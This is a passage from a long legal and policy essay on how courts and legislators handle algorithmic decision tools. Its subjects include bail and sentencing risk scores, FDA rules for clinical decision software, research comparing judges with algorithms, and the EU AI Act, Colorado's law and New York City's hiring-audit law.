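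His reasons did not concern trade secrets. A probation officer using the LSI-R rates matters such as the person's attitudes, companions and family life, and the judge might rate them differently after hearing the evidence. According to its manual, the LSI-R was also never designed to help set a just penalty. A defendant can dispute the officer's ratings in the ordinary way, by calling an employer or a relative as a witness, so existing procedure works better here than when an algorithm's weights are hidden.

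The same rule applies to people with low scores. In a companion case, *J.S. v. State* (Dickson, 2010), a man convicted of child molesting complained that the trial judge had not counted his relatively low LSI-R score in his favour. The court held that a low score was not a mitigating circumstance, just as a high score was not an aggravating one.

Bradley borrowed from *Malenchik* but was more cautious. Dickson had required no warning and had accepted research showing that the tools were valid. Bradley expressly declined to endorse any study, which was sensible given the evidence before her. A 2007 review for California's prison department had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study for the same department found that COMPAS's general scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but its violence scale did not.

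The limits are hard to apply in both states. If a high score persuades an Indiana judge not to suspend two years of a six-year sentence, the gross length is still six years, but the defendant may spend two more years in prison. A Wisconsin judge may use COMPAS to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community but not to determine whether to imprison them, and these are nearly the same decision when the only realistic alternatives are probation and prison.

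### Two bail cases about money

In two federal appeals over new bail systems, the challengers mainly claimed a right to the option of money bail, not a right to see or test a risk score.

In *Collins v. Daniel*, a woman arrested in New Mexico, a bail bond trade association and several state legislators challenged court rules under which judges should prefer release without a secured money bond. They argued that the Constitution entitled defendants to the option of money bail. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2019, partly because the association and the legislators had no standing to sue.

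In the New Jersey case *Holland v. Rosen* (2018), Brittan Holland, charged with assault, had agreed to home detention with an ankle monitor after prosecutors sought to keep him in jail. He and a company that insures bail bonds argued that the state had to treat money bail as an equal alternative to conditions like these. The Third Circuit found no such right in the federal Constitution and refused to suspend the state's bail system while the lawsuit continued.

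If Holland had won, a judge might have let him pay instead of wearing the monitor, but New Jersey's PSA scores would have stayed the same. The two rulings are evidence that states may move away from money bail, but they do not show that courts have examined bail algorithms and found them fair.

### A maximum score and a hamburger

California's Supreme Court has since shown how much a general rule of bail law can help a defendant with a high risk score. In January 2021, Gerald Kowalczyk tried six credit cards to buy a hamburger in San Mateo County. Three belonged to people who had lost them. The sixth card worked, but he then asked for a refund, which the manager refused, and left without the hamburger. Prosecutors charged him with identity theft, vandalism and theft of lost property, and a judge set bail at $75,000.

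Kowalczyk, who was homeless and unemployed, asked for release with drug conditions and electronic monitoring, or for lower bail. Another judge instead denied bail altogether. According to the California Court of Appeal's *In re Kowalczyk* (2022), he had the maximum score of 14 on the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, versions of which San Mateo uses. He also had 64 earlier convictions and had recently broken the conditions of supervised release. The judge thought his repeated property crimes endangered the public, but was not worried about the cardholders' safety.

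He later pleaded no contest to one misdemeanour in return for the time he had already served. That released him and made his petition moot, but the state Supreme Court decided the legal questions anyway because they were likely to arise again. The court accepted his argument nearly five years after such a ruling could have released him from jail.

Chief Justice Guerrero (2026), in *In re Kowalczyk*, held for a unanimous court that, outside capital cases, judges may order detention only in the two circumstances listed in the state constitution. The first covers felonies involving violence or sexual assault, if the judge finds a substantial likelihood that release would result in great bodily harm to others. The second covers felony defendants who the judge finds have threatened someone with great bodily harm and would probably carry out the threat. Both require strong evidence of the crime,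 and the judge must make these findings by clear and convincing evidence.

The court also stopped judges from getting around these limits by setting bail a defendant cannot pay. A judge must first find, again by clear and convincing evidence, that conditions such as check-ins or an ankle monitor would not be enough. If money bail is necessary, the defendant must generally be able to reasonably attain the amount. It need not be convenient, and a defendant who says he cannot pay must support the claim with reliable evidence. Guerrero left open what should happen when a wealthy defendant facing a long sentence is a serious flight risk.

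The opinion never mentions the risk score, but it limits what the score can justify. Because Kowalczyk's charges involved no violence, he was eligible for detention only if he had threatened someone with great bodily harm, whether his score was 2 or 14. Disclosure would have helped him much less, because he could have seen every factor and weight, found no mistake in the arithmetic, and still had the maximum score.

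The ruling also affects defendants who are eligible for detention. The PSA's violence flag would be weak evidence of a substantial likelihood of great bodily harm, because it was correct only about one time in ten in Multnomah County, and especially since an arrest for violence need not involve a serious injury. A prosecutor would need facts about the particular defendant.

Scores can still have considerable influence within these limits. A concurring opinion by Justice Groban lists conditions that judges can attach to release, such as curfews, random searches, drug tests and GPS monitoring. A high score could lead a judge to impose more of them. Appeal courts also defer to trial judges about dangerousness and will uphold a finding if any reasonable judge could have made it. If a trial judge relies heavily on a score and then cites other evidence that would support the result, an appeal is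 unlikely to reveal the score's influence.

*California Court Upholds Constitutional Pretrial Decisions*, published by Advancing Pretrial, the initiative that supports the PSA, welcomed the ruling as a step towards decisions based on clear legal criteria. The ruling is good evidence for the view that ordinary law can protect people from the consequences of a score. But the protection comes from California's constitution, and a defendant in a state that allows detention more widely could not claim it. California has also supplemented ordinary law with a statute, SB 36, which requires pretrial agencies that use risk tools to validate them and meet transparency requirements, according to the Judicial Council of California (2024).

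### Software that a doctor can check

American medical law contains a version of the same view. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but in December 2016 Congress excluded some programs that advise health professionals. The agency's current interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued on 29 January to replace a version only three weeks old. It is not binding. A program falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets all four of these conditions:

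- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient or carer.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

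For the last condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. A doctor should be able to tell whether the data represent her own patients and how well the software works for different groups. She should also learn when data about her current patient are missing or unexpected. The FDA wants adequate background information even when the software is proprietary.

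A developer could follow these recommendations without publishing its weights, and so keep part of its method secret. The recommendations also cover what Loomis's expert said the sentencing judge lacked, such as which population COMPAS compared Loomis with. They suggest a workable middle position between publishing everything and only warning the user that the method is secret.

The FDA also considers how much time the professional has. In one of its examples, a program predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against this program, even though the program gives a single result rather than a list of options. If the same program predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours, it would remain a focus of FDA oversight.

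The FDA reasons that someone making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. According to The National Law Review, the agency's 2026 revision removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition. The current text deals with urgency mainly under the fourth condition.

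The mammogram classifier fails the first condition because it analyses an image. It therefore remains a device even if an experienced radiologist reads every scan and makes the final decision. By contrast, one of the FDA's examples of software that is not a device is a program that uses the family history, earlier mammogram results and genetic status in a woman's records to recommend that her doctor consider more frequent screening. The doctor can check that advice against the same records and published guidelines.

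American device law is thus stricter about advisory software than *Loomis* was. It requires that the professional responsible for the decision also be able to examine the basis for the advice and have time to do so. The FDA has no authority over bail courts, but a judge with a few minutes for each defendant and a score whose weights are secret would meet neither requirement.

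## The view that an algorithm is easier to hold to account than a person

Disclosure and human review both rely on people being able to explain their decisions, and a third group of scholars thinks people are often bad at this. Suppose a recruiter rejects a woman and tells her that another applicant had more experience. He may be lying, or he may be sincere but mistaken. He can't judge her file afresh with a man's name on it, because he remembers reading it. If software had ranked the applicants, an investigator with access to it could change the name, run the ranking again and compare the results.

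On this view, the law should allow algorithms in serious decisions and require the records that let outsiders test them. Supporters often add that software predicts better than people. That claim needs separate evidence, because an algorithm may be accurate but hard to inspect, or the reverse.

### Motives and records

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes the fullest argument for this view, starting from the difficulty of proving discrimination. A gap between the hiring rates of men and women does not show what caused it, and the people who made the decisions may not know either. An eye-tracking study cited in the paper found that hiring managers spend about six seconds on a résumé, and psychologists have found that people often construct reasons for their decisions afterwards.

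Kleinberg and colleagues divide a typical machine-learning tool into two algorithms. The trainer takes data on past workers and produces the screener, which scores new applicants. People make the important choices before the trainer runs, when they decide which outcome it should predict, which facts about applicants it may use and which past workers to include. A police force that chooses the number of arrests as its outcome will get recruits who are good at making arrests, but perhaps not at building trust with residents. A standard training procedure then largely determines the screener. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore look for discrimination mainly in the human choices, each of which leaves a record that a company can store and hand over.

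The argument does not depend on reading source code, which the defence wanted in the New Jersey murder case. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can work out what an algorithm will do just by reading its code. With the software and its training data, however, an investigator could:

- change one fact in an application and see whether the score changes;
- retrain the software on the same data and see whether the new version predicts much better, which would suggest that the builder had tampered with the original or neglected it;
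- train it on invented data in which black applicants are the more productive group, and see whether it still favours white applicants;
- compare the outcome the company chose with what the company rewards in its own staff.

The last check could catch a company that picked a neutral-looking outcome to exclude people. If the company says it selects for punctuality because it values that most, years of its performance reviews and promotions may show that it doesn't.

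In one of the paper's examples, a firm prefers men as managers because women there have more often left within five years. This is unlawful disparate treatment whether a person or an algorithm applies the preference. A rejected woman would struggle to prove that a human manager reasoned this way, but an algorithm's training data and output could show that it had the same effect.

In disparate impact cases, software can also help show how much a fairer rule would reduce performance. Suppose a ranking of applicants for security guard jobs disadvantages older people, and the employer says the ranking is necessary for good performance. The same data can produce other rankings with smaller gaps between older and younger applicants. If one of them halves the gap and lowers predicted performance by only 1%, the employer will find it hard to defend the original.

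Changing one fact about an applicant can miss discrimination. If the software never receives an applicant's sex, changing that entry cannot alter the score, but a career break or a choice of college may act as a proxy for sex. Kleinberg and colleagues recognise this problem. An investigator would have to compare results across whole groups and then find which inputs produced the gap, which takes much more data than one applicant has.

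### Whether software faces a double standard

Coglianese and Lehr (2017) concluded in *Regulating by Robot* that American government agencies could use machine learning within existing legal doctrine. They tested it against procedural due process, equal protection, the duty to give reasons and the rule limiting how far Congress may hand over its power. Under the *Mathews* test for due process, for example, courts consider the risk of error, which an agency can measure more easily for an algorithm than for hundreds of separate officials.

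*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2018) argued that an agency can meet legal transparency requirements by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) suggested that responsible use of algorithms might serve expertise and democratic accountability better than the present system. But Coglianese and Lehr treated legality as only one test of whether an agency should use an algorithm, and their 2017 summary urged governments to keep ways for officials to engage empathically with the public.

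The teachers' case in Houston shows how much Coglianese and Lehr's argument depends on the word "responsible". The school district could describe in general terms what its scores measured, but it could not check that its supplier had calculated them correctly. An explanation of purpose and design would not have helped a teacher whose score was wrong. The argument is more convincing as a reason not to ban machine learning in government than as a defence of the systems agencies have bought.

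A related argument concerns fairness to the software's users. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) reviewed evidence that much human decision-making is opaque, and worried that regulators were holding automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. People usually justify what they do by citing reasons, not by describing their neural activity. They argued that explanations of software that supports or replaces human reasoning should not have to go deeper than that.

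In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduced the double standard argument to two premises, that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and that if so, it is a mistake to demand that AI be more transparent. He rejected it, replying that AI is opaque in a different way from people. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defended a double standard, describing two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

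A simpler reason to doubt the second premise is that a company can store its training data, whereas a recruiter cannot provide a complete record of his thoughts, which is why the law does not require one. A faulty screening algorithm may also affect thousands of applicants at many employers, while one prejudiced recruiter affects only those whose files he reads. Kleinberg and colleagues need a double standard, because their argument works only if developers keep records that nobody could demand from a person. Zerilli and colleagues argue well against requiring a full account of a neural network's internal workings, but less convincingly against requiring the materials for testing it.

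### Judges and software in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, is the founding study of whether software predicts better than judges. It used 758,027 pretrial release decisions in New York City. The researchers trained an algorithm on defendants whom judges had released, using facts such as age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The algorithm combines many small decision trees, each fitted to correct errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers then tested it on cases not used in training.

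In the simulation, jailing the same number of defendants but choosing them by predicted risk reduced crime by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The study uses "crime" in these figures to mean mainly missing court, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and about 56% of those released missed court.

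Kleinberg and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that accuracy itself can benefit disadvantaged groups. Black and Hispanic people made up about 90% of the city's jail inmates, so they would gain most from a large fall in detention.

### Defendants whose behaviour nobody observed

The simulation had to deal with the same gap in the data as the PSA, which was built without outcomes for defendants kept in jail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. As *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) points out, released defendants are not a random sample, so they may be a poor guide to those in jail.

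Suppose 100 defendants have identical records on paper. A judge releases 60 of them, and 6 of those (10%) miss court. She jails the other 40. An algorithm trained on those she released will predict a 10% risk for all 100. If she chose the 40 for reasons unrelated to their risk, the prediction is about right, and releasing everyone would lead to 10 missed hearings. But she may have jailed people who told her they planned to leave the state. If 20 of those 40 would have missed court, releasing everyone would lead to 26 missed hearings. The records are the same in both cases, so on their own they show only that the total would lie between 6 and 46.

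The researchers partly solved the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a court randomly assigns 100 similar defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The algorithm then picks the 10 people it rates riskiest among the 90 the lenient judge released. If 7 of those 10 missed court, jailing them would have left 80 people released and 11 missed hearings, 3 fewer than under the strict judge. This comparison requires no guesswork because the lenient judge released all 90 people, so their outcomes are known.

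The researchers applied this method to New York by comparing the most lenient fifth of judges with the next fifth. The second group jailed more people and had fewer missed hearings. If these judges had followed the algorithm's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction in missed hearings by jailing about 48% as many additional people. This is better evidence than the headline figures because it does not require assumptions about how jailed people would have behaved.

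The method starts with the defendants a lenient judge jailed and can only add to them. It cannot show what would happen if the court released someone whom even that judge detained, and a 42% cut in the jail population would mean releasing many such people. For that estimate, the researchers filled in the missing outcomes using those of released defendants with similar records, then checked how the result changed if jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested.

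*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring what judges know but the data omit can make both an algorithm's predictions and its evaluation misleading. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), such evaluations may yield only a range of possible results. The paper gets a single estimate by assuming that release is unrelated to behaviour among people with the same recorded facts, and that people of every recorded type have some chance of release and of detention.

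In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) returned to the New York cases to test whether judges who departed from the algorithm were making mistakes, since they may have had different aims or better information. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reported that Rambachan, in a separate paper, estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The estimate does not measure how much accuracy would improve if judges were replaced. It supports the claim that some judges misuse the information in front of them, but does not show that most do.

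### What a better prediction leaves open

The New York results come from a simulation, and the judges never received the algorithm's advice. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the fall in detention as feasible "in principle". Judges who are given a score can override it, and Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they did so, while the other 10% did better.

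Predicting who will miss court also does not show which response would work. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a bail decision has several steps, because the judge may set an amount and the defendant may be unable to pay it. Some people in the New York data were therefore in jail because they were poor, not because a judge had meant to detain them. A risk score does not show whether bail money makes a particular person more likely to return, or whether a text message the day before the hearing would work as well.

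Rearrest is a poor measure of crime where the police arrest some groups more readily than others. Kleinberg and colleagues respond with a hypothetical city in which black and white residents commit crimes at the same rate, but half of all arrests of black residents are false. An algorithm that isn't given defendants' race weighs every past arrest equally, so it overestimates the risk that black defendants will miss court. If it is given their race, it can correct for this by giving less weight to black defendants' past arrests. The authors acknowledge that American law may not allow this. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, however, accepted a similar argument about accuracy when it allowed COMPAS to use sex.

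The correction works in the example on the assumption that the court records missed hearings accurately. If the algorithm predicts rearrest instead, false arrests distort the outcome as well as the inputs, and knowing a defendant's race does not reveal which arrests were false. The PSA's scores for a new arrest and a new violent arrest both have this problem, because those outcomes depend on police decisions.

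Researchers can at least measure some unfair differences in a model and correct them with a precision that would be hard to achieve with a judge's habits. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) studied cases in which an algorithm's inputs differed systematically between defendants who would have behaved the same way. They used the near-random assignment of New York bail judges to estimate these differences, and their new algorithms eliminated this kind of discrimination and were also more accurate.

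Even a perfect prediction would not determine how much risk justifies jail. In the New York simulation, an algorithm could reduce either missed hearings or the number of people in jail, and someone has to choose between them. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that an algorithm forces officials to state the trade-off that judges now make without stating it. This is an advantage, but the law may rule out some options, as *Kowalczyk* did in California.

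### Comparisons outside New York

The New York algorithm's results are weak evidence about the products that courts buy. *Psychological AI*, an article on designing algorithms around human psychology, reports that COMPAS, one such product, predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task, even though it uses more than 130 variables.

Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* reports a field experiment in hiring. A large company trained an algorithm to predict which candidates for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews. The algorithm then overrode human screeners in randomly chosen cases, so the company interviewed some people it would otherwise have rejected and could see how they performed. The algorithm's picks did better at interview and were more productive once hired.

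The company had trained the algorithm on its screeners' past decisions. Cowgill argues that inconsistency in such decisions can help an algorithm avoid reproducing the screeners' bias. If screeners usually reject applicants from little-known universities but occasionally let one through, and those few do well, the data show that the usual rule is a poor one. His model suggests that algorithms will more often reduce bias than remove it. The experiment is good evidence about one employer and one kind of job, but screeners elsewhere may never let unusual candidates through.

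*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) compared a Microsoft diagnostic system with 21 doctors on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a short description, and the doctor or the software then asked questions and ordered tests. The system reached the right diagnosis in about 80% of cases, against an average of 20% for the doctors. However, the doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or internet searches. Every patient was also ill, so the study could not show how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people.

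### Who can run the tests

A rejected applicant does not normally have access to the screening algorithm, its training data or the other applicants' files. Without them she cannot run any of the tests that make an algorithm easier to question than a person. Even the organization using the algorithm may be unable to run them, as in Houston.

Kleinberg and colleagues warn that unregulated algorithms could make discrimination even harder to detect than it is now, and they do not assume that developers will open their systems voluntarily. In *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) conceded that algorithms as then used could increase the risk of discrimination. Public agencies face a particular difficulty because they often buy software from companies that want to protect its commercial value. Once an agency depends on a supplier, the supplier can also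 charge a high price for updates, and the agency may keep using predictions based on old data.

They propose requiring companies to store an algorithm's training data and other components and make them available for examination. A court can order disclosure during a lawsuit, but a company cannot hand over training data it has already deleted. They compare the cost with that of American financial regulation after the 2008 crash, when Congress required firms to keep records of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market.

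## The view that duties must be set in advance

A company decides which training data to keep long before a rejected applicant sees a lawyer, so a duty to keep it has to exist in advance. Supporters of a fourth view apply the same reasoning to testing and disclosure. They want the law to require developers to test and document an algorithm before selling it, and deployers to tell people when they use it, whether or not anyone has complained.

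Supporters of this view argue that lawsuits start too late and help too few people. Suppose software ranks a 55-year-old woman 212th out of 400 applicants, and the recruiter rejects her without opening her file. She does not know that software ranked her, so she has no reason to ask how it works and no evidence to show a lawyer. The disability claimants in Idaho at least received notice of their budgets, but even their case has lasted for years.

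Governments already regulate medicines and many medical devices before sale, because patients cannot test them and compensation does not undo an injury. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, extends this approach to software used in recruitment and criminal justice.

### Which systems Europe treats as high-risk

The Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out two routes into that class. One route, through Annex I, covers AI that is a product or a safety component of a product, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The other covers uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, law enforcement and the administration of justice.

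The AI Act Service Desk's *Employment*, a page of examples from the European Commission, classifies software that scores or ranks job applicants as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because the scores are still a primary input to the decision. This answers the view that existing law is enough when an algorithm only advises.

An Annex III system is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance if it does not materially influence the decision. It must also fit one of four descriptions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for someone else's assessment. The Commission would exempt software that schedules interviews or confirms that an applicant is a member of the bar. Software that profiles people, by automatically evaluating traits such as their reliability or behaviour, is never exempt.

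The developer makes the first judgement about whether its own system is exempt. It must write down its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. Regulators can ask to see those reasons.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* lists as high-risk the tools that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. These tools cannot qualify for an exemption because they profile people. The Act also bans software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. In the Commission's examples, tools used after an arrest or conviction fall outside the ban because they also draw on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

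It is unclear how the AI Act would apply if a European court used a tool like the PSA. The Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, and a printed table of nine factors and their points may not qualify. The Commission's examples also concern reoffending, while one of the PSA's scores predicts missed hearings. A separate entry covers software that helps judges interpret facts or apply the law to them, but according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, it excludes tools that only transcribe hearings or assign cases.

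Diagnostic software is usually high-risk under Annex I because most AI medical devices need an outside assessment, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. Guidance from MDCG (2025), the EU's coordination group for medical devices, counts devices in classes IIa, IIb and III as high-risk, but not most devices in the lowest class or those that a hospital makes for its own use.

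### What developers and deployers must do

Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. A developer that picks its measure after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the system look good.

Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The developer must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and try to correct them. It must also consider the setting in which people will use the system. A hospital that buys a mammogram classifier developed on another country's patients would have reason to ask how the developer met that requirement.

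Testing for bias often requires sensitive information that companies are reluctant to hold, such as people's ethnicity. The Act therefore lets developers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary, under conditions that include tight security and deletion once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 amendment extends this permission to deployers and to developers of other AI systems, but it does not require them to run the tests.

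The system must also record events automatically, and its developer must prepare technical documentation for regulators. Deployers get shorter instructions, which must state how accurate the system is, what could reduce its accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. Some of these requirements would have helped Houston's school district, which had no way to check its teachers' scores.

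AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out what deployers owe. They must:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative;
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- suspend the system and alert the developer and the regulator if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
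- tell people when an Annex III system makes or assists in a decision about them.

According to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the developer must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias. Whether that awareness is enough to change what a busy recruiter does is a separate empirical question.

These rules would create many of the records that Kleinberg and colleagues wanted, but mostly for regulators. A rejected applicant has no right under the Act to read the technical documentation, and six months is a short time for someone who must first discover that she may have a claim. The Act itself does not entitle her to compensation, so she would have to rely on other law, such as discrimination law or, for a defective product that injures someone, the EU's Product Liability Directive.

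### A right to an explanation that leaves out most patients

The applicant does have a right to an explanation under Article 86. When a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the person affected may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other EU or national law can restrict the right.

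The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act contained no right to explanation. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) argues that the right adds only a limited amount to existing law, partly because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR does so for many automated decisions. The right is mainly useful when software advises and a person decides, since the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply. An applicant can also use it without going to court. But if a developer wrongly exempts its own system from the high-risk class, the applicant may not get an explanation.

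Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and most diagnostic devices are high-risk through Annex I instead. A woman whose mammogram a classifier misread therefore has no right to an explanation under it. Ankolekar (2026) writes in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that the Act and the GDPR give patients legal grounds to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations. For most diagnostic devices, any such right has to come from the GDPR or national medical law. Annex III does include some health-related uses, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency or decides who is eligible for public healthcare.

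The gap is hard to justify given the purpose of the right. The right lets someone rejected for a job ask what part the software played, but not someone whose cancer was missed. Patients have other protections, including the doctor's duty to inform them and the outside assessment of the device, but they may still not learn whether the radiologist relied on a flag from the software.

### The delay agreed in 2026

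The main high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It also states that compliance was more burdensome than expected.

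| | Software that ranks applicants | Court tool that predicts reoffending | Mammogram classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route into the high-risk class | Annex III | Annex III | Annex I |
| Main duties start | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Covered by Article 86 | Yes | Yes, subject to legal restrictions | No |

Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the date given in *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry. The amendment postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

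For now, the right may still have no practical effect. The postponed sections contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so a deployer could argue that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists recruitment software, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it. The deployer could also cite a transitional rule. For high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed duties begin, the Act applies to developers and deployers only if the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this rule covers every recruitment system now in use and limits every part of the Act except the bans, so it would also limit Article 86.

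The duty to tell people that an Annex III system was involved has certainly been postponed. When deployers give that notice, they should also tell people about their right to an explanation, according to a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Until December 2027, an applicant may have a right to ask about software that the Act does not require anyone to tell her about. Supporters of advance duties set out to fix this weakness of lawsuits.

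The transitional rule could also exempt systems sold well after 2027. A developer that first sells a ranking system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design can keep selling it to new customers without meeting the new duties. Developers therefore have a reason to release products early and avoid redesigning them, even when a redesign would reduce bias. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a court's risk tool, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

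Medical devices may get a different regime. Manufacturers already have to comply with EU device law, and their trade association, MedTech Europe, complained that the amendment kept parallel requirements under both laws. The amendment does require the Commission to identify, by August 2027, duties it can limit because product law gives equivalent protection. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further by removing AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, while letting the Commission adopt specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School. The European Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU.

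### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado passed the first broad American law of this kind, the AI Act (SB 24-205), in May 2024. It covered algorithms that were a substantial factor in important decisions about matters such as jobs, health care, insurance and housing. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. Most deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year.

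The Act also required deployers to tell people about the algorithm before the decision. If the decision went against them, the deployer had to give the reasons, let them correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so a rejected applicant could not have sued under it.

None of this took effect. Legislators first moved the start date from February to June 2026. SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, then repealed the Act and replaced it with a law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" a decision and deals with notice, explanation, correction and human review. Explanation and correction come after an unfavourable result, so they do more to help people contest it than to prevent it.

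Much will depend on how officials and courts apply "materially influence", a phrase close to the one in the EU's exemption. Suppose a recruiter opens all 400 applications but reads them in the order the software suggests, and stops paying close attention after the first 50. Under the Commission's approach to ranking tools, the software would count as a material influence because its scores are a primary input. If the test were only whether the recruiter could still choose someone else, almost no advisory software would count.

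State laws like Colorado's also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 Act in particular. The task force could argue, for example, that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. It has to persuade judges because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override the states by statute, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

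### New York City's audits in practice

New York City has enforced advance duties for hiring software since July 2023, so it is a better test of the idea than laws that have only just taken effect. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

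The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. It does not have to cover age or disability. Suppose the tool advances 60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives women an impact ratio of 0.70. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

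The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer whose recruiters look at the score along with several other factors can decide that the law does not apply, and outsiders cannot easily check that decision.

Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024). Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, and found published audits from 18 and notices about the tools from 13. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit, since the employer might be breaking the law, might use no such software, or might have concluded that its software was outside the definition. The study therefore shows that an applicant usually could not find out whether an employer had broken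 the law, but not how many of the 95% without a published audit had done so.

Publishing a low impact ratio also gives rejected applicants useful evidence for a discrimination claim, so an employer's lawyers may prefer to argue that its tool is not covered. Published audits are therefore likely to show better results than an audit of the average tool would.

The city's enforcement did little to counter this. In an audit published in December 2025, New York's state comptroller found that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

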